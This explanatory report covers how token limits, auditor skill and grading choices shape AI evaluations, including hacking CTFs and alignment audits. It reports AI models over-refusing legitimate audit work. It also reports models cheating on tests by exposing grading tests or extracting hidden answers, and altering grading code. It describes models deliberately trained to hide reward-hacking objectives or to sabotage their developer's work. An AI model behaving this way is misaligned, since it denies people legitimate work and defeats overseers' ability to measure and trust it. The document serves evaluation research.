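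Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million. That gain, about 5 points per doubling, could take the model across a danger threshold. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not show the same steady gains.

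AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to find out how far the pattern holds outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same ReAct scaffold throughout. With earlier data added from two hacking tests, the full set covers twelve models. Each model made five attempts at each task in each condition. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older parts. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was right.

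The table compares scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at the experiment's own limits.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a computer terminal | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
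| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues give each a range of plus or minus 10 to 11 points, and they used only twelve FrontierMath problems.

The small gains on software depend on the starting point. Where typical budgets vary, the table counts only the gain above the top of the range. For Terminal-Bench, the top of the range corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest the benchmark allows for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be right because most of the gain on software comes between 1 million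 tokens and the top of the typical range. Whether an auditor misses that gain depends on where in the range they stop.

Readers often can't tell what token limit was used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, including developers' own reports, and found that 69% did not state a token limit.

A larger token budget hardly improved scores on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. A model that gives medical advice can't check its answers this way. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold or a better grader might have shown larger gains.

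Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. The second figure may still overstate the practical gain, because the experiment counted an attempt as solved if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer suits a hacking audit, because a hacker can see which of twenty attempts got into the server. But someone who gets twenty different laboratory protocols from a model may have no safe way to find the one that works.

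Two auditors with the same token budget can also report different findings if they divide the tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because some problems need a long run of uninterrupted work.

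### A capped run is a censored observation

If a model fails within the token budget, the auditor learns only that it did not succeed in time. Suppose that in a given run the model would need T tokens to solve the task, where T is infinite if it never would. With a cap of B tokens, the auditor learns T if it is no greater than B, and otherwise learns only that T is greater than B. Statisticians call the second case a censored observation. When a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers likewise know only that those patients survived at least until the end of the trial.

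The score at a cap of B tokens is an estimate of

F(B) = the probability that T ≤ B.

F(B), the success rate within a budget of B tokens, can rise as B increases but can never fall, so a capped score is a lower bound on what the model would achieve with the same scaffold and more tokens. An auditor can calculate F(B) for every budget up to the cap from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens had been used at each success. Those runs give no direct information about performance beyond the cap.

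In another invented example, an auditor makes 100 runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. The model solves the task in 40 runs, gives up in 25, and is still working when it reaches the cap in the other 35. The auditor reports a 40% success rate. If the model never returns to a task after giving up, its success rate with unlimited tokens is between 40% and 75%. If the model had instead given up in 55 runs and reached the cap in 5, the auditor would still report 40%, but the success rate with unlimited tokens would be at most 45%.

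In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, when the models had feedback, the token limit ended about 39% of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, 14% on FrontierMath and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The software stopped the rest because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens would not have helped those attempts unless something else in the setup had changed, such as adding an instruction to try a new approach.

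Even very large token caps can cut runs off too early to show whether the model would have succeeded. Scores were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks, and for all six at 10 million on Terminal-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as having levelled off when its score rose by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

### Why caps hit the longest tasks first

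A token cap lowers scores more on long tasks, because they need more tokens. For 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The token count rose roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Tasks varied widely around this trend, and the comparison includes only tasks that some model had solved.

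Suppose that a model needs 2 million tokens for a task that takes a human one hour, and that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the human time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model can't finish any task that takes a human longer than an hour and a quarter. With a cap of 50 million, the limit is 25 hours. An audit with the lower cap therefore can't show whether the model could carry out a day-long attack if it had more tokens.

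A low token budget can hide differences between models, as one of AISI's own tests shows. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends in the theft of data from an internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At 2.5 million, the cap AISI had used for its other hacking tasks, every model would have failed to finish, and the result would not have separated the models that could complete the attack from those that couldn't.

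A larger budget doesn't make up for missing ability. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the attack, while Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview completed most of the steps on average before levelling off.

Token caps have a large effect on time horizons because they cut off the longest tasks. AISI defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is a sevenfold increase from a twentyfold larger budget, presumably because some of the longer tasks were too hard for the models even with enough tokens.

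### Why newer models gain more

Older models often used large token budgets poorly. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes, and then repeated themselves. Extra tokens mostly just raised the cost, so modest caps did little harm until recently. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change with models released around November 2025, which could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed.

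McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on the same tasks to find the source of the improvement. Newer models solved tasks that their predecessors never solved on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. This gain was larger for harder tasks on four of the benchmarks, though clearly so on only three. Newer models were also more reliable at tasks their predecessors could solve, except on HealthBench. Reductions in the number of tokens needed to solve a task were less consistent, with no clear improvement on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

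Newer models benefit more from a large token budget because much of their advantage lies in hard tasks, which take many tokens to solve. If the main change were that they used fewer tokens, they would reach their best scores sooner and a cap would lower their scores less. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

A fixed token cap can hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the growth in hacking time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. On all five main benchmarks, the advantage of ten short attempts over one long attempt was generally smaller for newer models, so an auditor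 who keeps using many short runs may underestimate a newer model even with the same total budget.

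## How much depends on the skill of the auditor?

A large token budget doesn't help much if the auditor has chosen a poor setup. On ARC-AGI-3, the better harness was also cheaper at the "max" setting. To choose it, an auditor had to know that the model plays better when it can see its earlier reasoning.

An auditor's effort determines how many setups she can test, and her skill helps her choose which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she can think of 100 setups, that 4 of them would bring out a dangerous capability, and that she has time to test 10. If she picks at random, she has a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. A more skilled auditor might rule out 80 of the useless setups in advance because she knows the subject and has seen similar models fail. Her chance with 10 tests is 96%. The unskilled auditor could make up for her lack of skill in this case, but she would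 have to test 54 setups, about five times as many. If she had not thought of any of the four good setups, more tests of the setups on her list would not help.

### What skilled auditors know

Part of an auditor's skill is knowledge of the subject. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Palisade Research prepared models for a set of hacking puzzles. The team installed a code-breaking program that human competitors commonly use, along with other software the models had tried to run.

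They also read the logs, which showed that the models often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. Logs can also reveal refusals and faulty tools, as with the model whose commands OpenCode could not read.

The AI Security Institute has put some of this knowledge in a checklist for its own staff. Parts of the checklist are ordinary scientific method, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot study, and keeping tuning data separate from test data. It also advises on designing prompts and scaffolds and on fixing obvious failures. But the Institute considers the norms for the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation to be still evolving. What works on one model or task often fails on another, so experience is hard to turn into rules. The Institute's researchers report failed attempts as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

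### Successive teams on the same hacking tasks

Turtayev and colleagues took their puzzles from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks that *InterCode* (2023) collected from a practice site for high-school students. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which players break into a system to find a hidden string of text, the flag.

Scores on these tasks rose a great deal as new teams tried them. InterCode reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In 2024, a DeepMind team reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and another team reached 72 out of 100 with a scaffold called EnIGMA. Turtayev and colleagues then solved 81 out of 85, using mainly GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1-preview for planning.

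These scores don't measure skill alone, because the teams used different models, numbers of attempts and task lists. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks that they considered unsolvable, for example because the web pages needed no longer existed. That change alone would raise a score of 40% (40 out of 100 tasks) to 47% (40 out of 85).

Their results for GPT-4o without help from o1-preview make a better comparison. With an agent based on the original InterCode design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 with up to ten attempts. With the redesigned agent, it solved 79 with up to five attempts. The new agent could see everything it had done so far, reasoned before each command, and had better tools. It also had up to 30 turns per attempt instead of 10, but cutting the best version back to 10 turns lowered the number of tasks solved by only 4. Undoing any other single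 change to the design lowered it by between 2 and 8.

GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers would probably have helped the old agent too, so they are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

It is harder to say whether the improvement came from skill or effort. Palisade spent about five weeks on the work, and another team might have found the same changes in that time. But Turtayev and colleagues describe their methods as simple and well known, so the earlier teams could have tried most of them. Once Palisade published its design, anyone could copy it without the skill or the five weeks. An audit finding can therefore depend on when the auditor did the work as well as on her skill.

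### Open contests

Palisade then tried to draw on the skill of outside teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in March 2025 that let these teams enter their own AI agents.

The contest "AI vs. Humans" had 20 challenges, a 48-hour limit, and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade used tests of its own agent, which had done so well on InterCode-CTF, to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges. In the contest, that agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. If Palisade had relied on its own agent, it would have underestimated what other people could elicit.

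Three top agents each solved 19 challenges, but they took very different amounts of work to develop. A team called CAI spent about 500 developer-hours on its agent. A contestant called Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, mostly by rewriting prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing flags. Palisade's other entry was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a prompt for solving this type of challenge.

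The contest was too easy to show differences between agents that each missed only one challenge, so it doesn't establish that 17 well-used hours achieve as much as 500. Claude Code also already includes a great deal of its developer's work.

The other contest, "Cyber Apocalypse", had 62 harder challenges. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade had not designed its harness to connect to external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. This mistake could account for most of the gap between CAI and Palisade's best agent. If CAI did equally well on challenges with and without external machines, only about 7 of its 20 successes came from challenges that Palisade's agents could attempt.

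Neither contest isolates the effect of skill, because teams could choose their own models. The results also depend on who enters. None of the nine start-ups that Palisade invited took part, and CAI, which did best in both contests, entered without an invitation.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a hacking contest, everyone knows what counts as success. But an auditor looking for unknown problems in a model has to decide what to look for, and she can't learn from a score that she has missed something.

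*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an auditing game, in which researchers train a problem into a model and teams try to find it without being told what it is. The researchers trained this model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers instead of doing what the developers intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

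This is the best-known experiment with human auditors, but it doesn't show how much their skill mattered, because the teams had different access to the model, which probably made a large difference. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had AI agents play the same game and found that tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. A team without such tools would have been at a disadvantage however skilled it was.

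Four teams are also too few to estimate how often auditors succeed. Even if the teams had been equal in skill and access, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

### Automated auditors

Bricken and colleagues used AI agents partly because human auditors vary in skill, can't play the same game twice, and are too scarce for a large experiment. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like. If two organisations run the same agent with the same settings, differences between their staff should matter less.

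A single auditing agent won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent agents would have a 43% chance of including at least one winner, so pooling seems to have helped less than it could have. Perhaps the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or correct findings got lost among wrong ones.

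AuditBench shows how much an agent depends on the people who design its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

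With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding text completion, in which the target model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format, didn't help. The agent never used this tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a version that wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all for the agent, and success rose to 58.0%. Another tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

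The agent used the same model and token limit throughout, so these differences come from the tools. Some of the improvement may reflect extra effort, because the limit did not count the text the tools produced. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the models that were hardest to audit.

### Telling the auditor what to look for

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, also depends on choices people make in advance. An auditor model receives a short "seed instruction", invents a scenario, and plays it out with the target model. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic developed its auditing agents because models can behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand.

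Petri's standard seed instructions concern misaligned behaviour, so they may miss other problems. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted odd preferences in models and then tried to find them. Because the standard version of Petri was expected to miss many of these preferences, the paper used new seed instructions and a new scoring procedure. It also had the auditor ask isolated questions, because long conversations tended to hide the preferences. These changes took the kind of knowledge that a skilled human auditor would need. The wording of a seed instruction may also affect the result, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) added rephrased versions of its instructions to reduce this risk.

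*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Petri's results depend on the auditor model and on the material it receives. In the audits for reward hacking, the target worked on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The table gives the average scores for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 as the target, on a scale from 1 (no sign of reward hacking) to 10. Each figure comes from 20 audits, and the auditor had 60 turns in each.

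| Auditor model | No extra material | With a real codebase | With transcripts and a summary of a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Someone who ran Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and no extra material would conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats, while someone who gave Grok 4.5 the benchmark material would conclude that it nearly always does. The benchmark's summary without the transcripts produced most of the increase. The summary may have served as domain knowledge about the kinds of situation that lead a model to cheat. But when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer made a difference.

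The gap between the two auditor models may not reflect a difference in skill. Slater and colleagues chose Grok 4.5 partly because it has fewer guardrails, and they ran it with more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of harmful requests, OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work as an auditor. A higher score is not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the true rate of reward hacking in ordinary use. The codebase may have lowered the scores by making the scenario more realistic, or by limiting what the auditor could invent. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot before the main study.

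Instructions can even determine whether an automated auditor attempts the work. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit small neural networks they had trained on simulated patients to predict deaths from a type of stroke. One network was trained on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, and Astra had to find the group whose risk the network underestimated. In related tasks, it had to repair the network.

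When the only general instruction was to answer the user's request, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that a distortion can't be identified without a standard of comparison. This is mathematically correct, but an auditor can choose a reasonable standard and proceed. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to make such choices itself and give its best estimate, it declined none of 24 tasks.

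Access to tools also affected the results. With the longer instruction but no tools, Astra found the affected group in two of three runs. When it could also run calculations, it found the group in all six runs and identified its boundaries almost exactly. In a separate test, Astra used calculations to look for a relationship that Liu and Yang had planted in the training data. It recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and had no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. These networks are far simpler than a general-purpose model, and most conditions had only three runs.

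A short program without any AI also found the affected group. It took less than a second and was about as accurate as the best of the weaker models Liu and Yang tested. But they had designed its search knowing what form the problem took. Astra had to work out for itself how to search, which is a large part of what a skilled auditor does.

### Reading the results

Automated auditors can produce more transcripts than anyone can read, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this step on five versions of Claude in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained three of the versions to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it from auditors. The automated auditor Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, but its summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

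Bowman, who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits, then examined them without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly within two hours. The evidence against the other two saboteurs was already in the transcripts, and Petri had usually flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. That evidence was lost in the overall summaries because all five models often misbehaved in unrelated ways. Bowman found many of the clearest examples by reading transcripts that had scored highly for bizarre behaviour.

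According to Treutlein and colleagues, Petri would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The experiment also had only one human auditor, who was unusually experienced, so it shows that an expert can add a lot to an automated audit but not how much a less experienced person would have missed.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave human teams of different skill the same model, access and budget. Palisade's contests let teams choose their models, the teams in the hidden-objective game had different access, and AuditBench varied the tools given to a single AI agent. There is therefore no good estimate of how much of the disagreement between two human auditors comes from differences in skill.

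The missing experiment would need many teams. Even if expert teams found a hidden problem 90% of the time and less experienced teams 50% of the time, researchers would need about 20 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Bricken and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. AI agents are easier to find but are imperfect substitutes, because they sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of what they have learned during a long investigation.

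## Do independent evaluators of the same model agree?

No one has yet compared human teams of different skill under equal conditions, but several organisations have tested the same model and published their scores. The scores can be very close when the evaluators have few decisions to make.

Agreement on a fixed benchmark mainly shows that both evaluators ran it competently, because the benchmark sets the tasks and grading rules. Auditors of dangerous capabilities have to make more choices themselves.

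### Three institutes and a school maths test

Even on a fixed benchmark, competent teams can get different results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed to the longer name used earlier), describes a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the US, UK and Singapore institutes in late 2024. One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples.

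Singapore still measured 89.9%, compared with 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to the token limits they had set for the model's reasoning and the way their programs extracted the final answer from its text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about three-fifths of the errors in its first result had come from the test setup rather than the model. The UK score stayed 1.6 points below the US one, slightly more than the stated margins of error allow for.

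The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The UK team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The US team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time tuning the prompt to the test, and got 82.7. The teams deliberately used different prompts to see how much prompting mattered, so debugging could not have removed the differences, and each score is correct for its setup.

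The pilot is a rare case of three teams publishing separate scores for one model on one test. But the teams met weekly to coordinate, the tests were easy, and the model answered questions without having to use tools. Auditors working alone on harder tasks would probably disagree more.

### The joint exercise on agents

The Network's January 2026 exercise used harder tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking.

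For the hacking part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The tests covered two openly available models, labelled Model E and Model F. The tasks were the 40 professional-level puzzles in the Cybench benchmark and 79 puzzles from InterCode-CTF, where Palisade had greatly improved GPT-4o's results.

All three teams started from the same baseline. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.7, made 10 attempts at each task, allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and let the model run terminal commands and Python code. Each team then varied different settings, usually one at a time:

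| Setting | Variations |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 |
| Token limit | 5 million |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on reasoning, or step-by-step reasoning with an example |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no terminal tools |

Three teams ran a shared baseline, which could have measured inter-auditor reliability directly. But Seah and colleagues present the results by model and benchmark, not by institute, so readers can't tell how closely the three teams' scores matched. The exercise does show how far the scores would have moved if the teams had chosen different settings.

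For these two models, most settings mattered little. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved about 68% of attempts on InterCode-CTF but only 11% on Cybench. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing one kind of tool. Raising the temperature hurt Model E, whose average score on InterCode-CTF fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. (The list of key findings attributes this decline to Model F, but the detailed results show it for Model E.)

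Doubling the token limit barely helped Model E, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. In 55% of all its attempts, Model E got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. The newer models that benefit from 50 million tokens may behave differently.

Removing the Python tool had little effect because Python was still installed on the test machine, so models could run it from the terminal. But on InterCode-CTF, Model E used 13 times as many tokens without the tool, and Model F used 120 times as many. With a much lower token cap, removing the tool might have lowered the scores considerably.

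Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, instead of averaging across attempts, could have mattered more than most of these settings. On InterCode-CTF, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39.

The participants divided the analysis among themselves, and their conclusions don't always match. The statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts, while a separate section on prompts concludes that structured ones reduce performance. On InterCode-CTF, for example, one structured prompt lowered Model F's score from 56.5% to 50.8%. That drop may be real but too small to establish with 79 tasks. Still, readers would get different advice from the two sections, although both are based on the same runs.

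### What auditors find in the logs

Evaluators can check whether a score reflects a model's ability by reading the logs. In the joint exercise, both models failed one InterCode-CTF task in all ten attempts. The logs showed that the test machine could not download a file the models needed, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a file.

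Different methods of analyzing the logs also gave different results. A search for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" found signs of a faulty environment in 40% of Model F's failures on InterCode-CTF and 13% of Model E's. A language model that read the baseline logs found broadly similar problems for both models, including file errors in about half of all runs. The two methods counted somewhat different things. An auditor who used only the phrase search might have concluded that Model F's score was much less reliable than Model E's.

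Phrase searches can also miss a lot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a Cybench test with unexpectedly low scores. In some of the low-scoring runs, the model had declined to take important steps because they were "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently.

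In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a check can change a result. They examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, where an agent has to help simulated customers while following airline policy. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts, which is much stricter than pass@5.

The logs showed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Leaving these tasks out raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Half of the benchmark had therefore provided almost no information about ability.

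Kirgis and colleagues' results call for some caution because they began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Removing low-scoring tasks always raises the average, even if the tasks are difficult rather than faulty, so they checked each suspect task by hand. They later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. Because the two teams worked separately, this overlap is better evidence that the faults are real than Kirgis and colleagues' own confidence.

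Log analysis can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs or changed the code that graded them. But a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two auditors could therefore correct the same raw score in opposite directions, depending on which faults each noticed.

Some disagreements remain even after evaluators read the same log. In the fraud part of the joint exercise, an agent sometimes started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The human graders failed it for partly complying, while some of the language models grading the logs passed it because it had not finished. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding how to grade such cases before the test. For instance, an agent that sends someone's personal data to a doctor passes or fails depending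 on whether that is considered harmless.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

One grading decision changed METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than any choice in the joint exercise did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

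The time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three, and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if the auditor counts the cheating attempts as failures, 40% if the auditor excludes them, and 70% if the auditor counts them as successes.

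Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time. The result is likely to be too low, because some models may cheat on tasks they could have solved, although any cheating that METR didn't detect raises it. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well as in its honest attempts at the same tasks, which overstates its ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Starace's exclusion of failed runs on GAIA raised a similar problem.

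METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure looks more plausible, but it depends on how well METR detected cheating and on the decision to count cheating as failure. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another auditor might have found a different rate.

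How an audit should score stolen answers depends on its purpose. If it tests whether a model can do a software engineer's job, there is good reason to count them as failures. In a hacking audit, breaking into the grading system may itself be a sign of the dangerous skill being tested.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It based this partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The disputed measurement therefore mattered less to the conclusion than the size of the disagreement suggests. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

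### Joint tests and exchanged tests

Joint testing by two organisations doesn't necessarily give readers a second opinion on a model. In 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute largely used its own tasks, so a difference between their scores could come from the tasks as easily as from the testers.

In July 2026 the same two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.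 A joint assessment can't show whether the institutes would have reached the same result separately, though working together may have helped them catch each other's mistakes.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. The tests mostly covered behaviour such as flattering users, making up facts and giving in to harmful requests. Both companies also had results for their own models, but each used its own tests. If a model looks safer on one company's test than on the other's, the companies may have measured different behaviour. Comparing the companies as auditors would have required both to run the same test on the same model, or at least to try to answer the same precise question about it.

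### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators appear to disagree clearly about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, while developers keep control of closed ones. Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its overall capability index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives four to seven months for hacking alone. CAISI (2026) estimates that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by about eight months across five subjects. DeepSeek admitted to lagging by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign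 Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Sorting the estimates by model and subject removes some of the conflict. The table includes two more estimates, one from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used the Artificial Analysis index.

| Open-weight model | Subject | Evaluator | Lag (months) |
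|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
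| Best open models since January 2026 | Overall index | Epoch AI | 4 |

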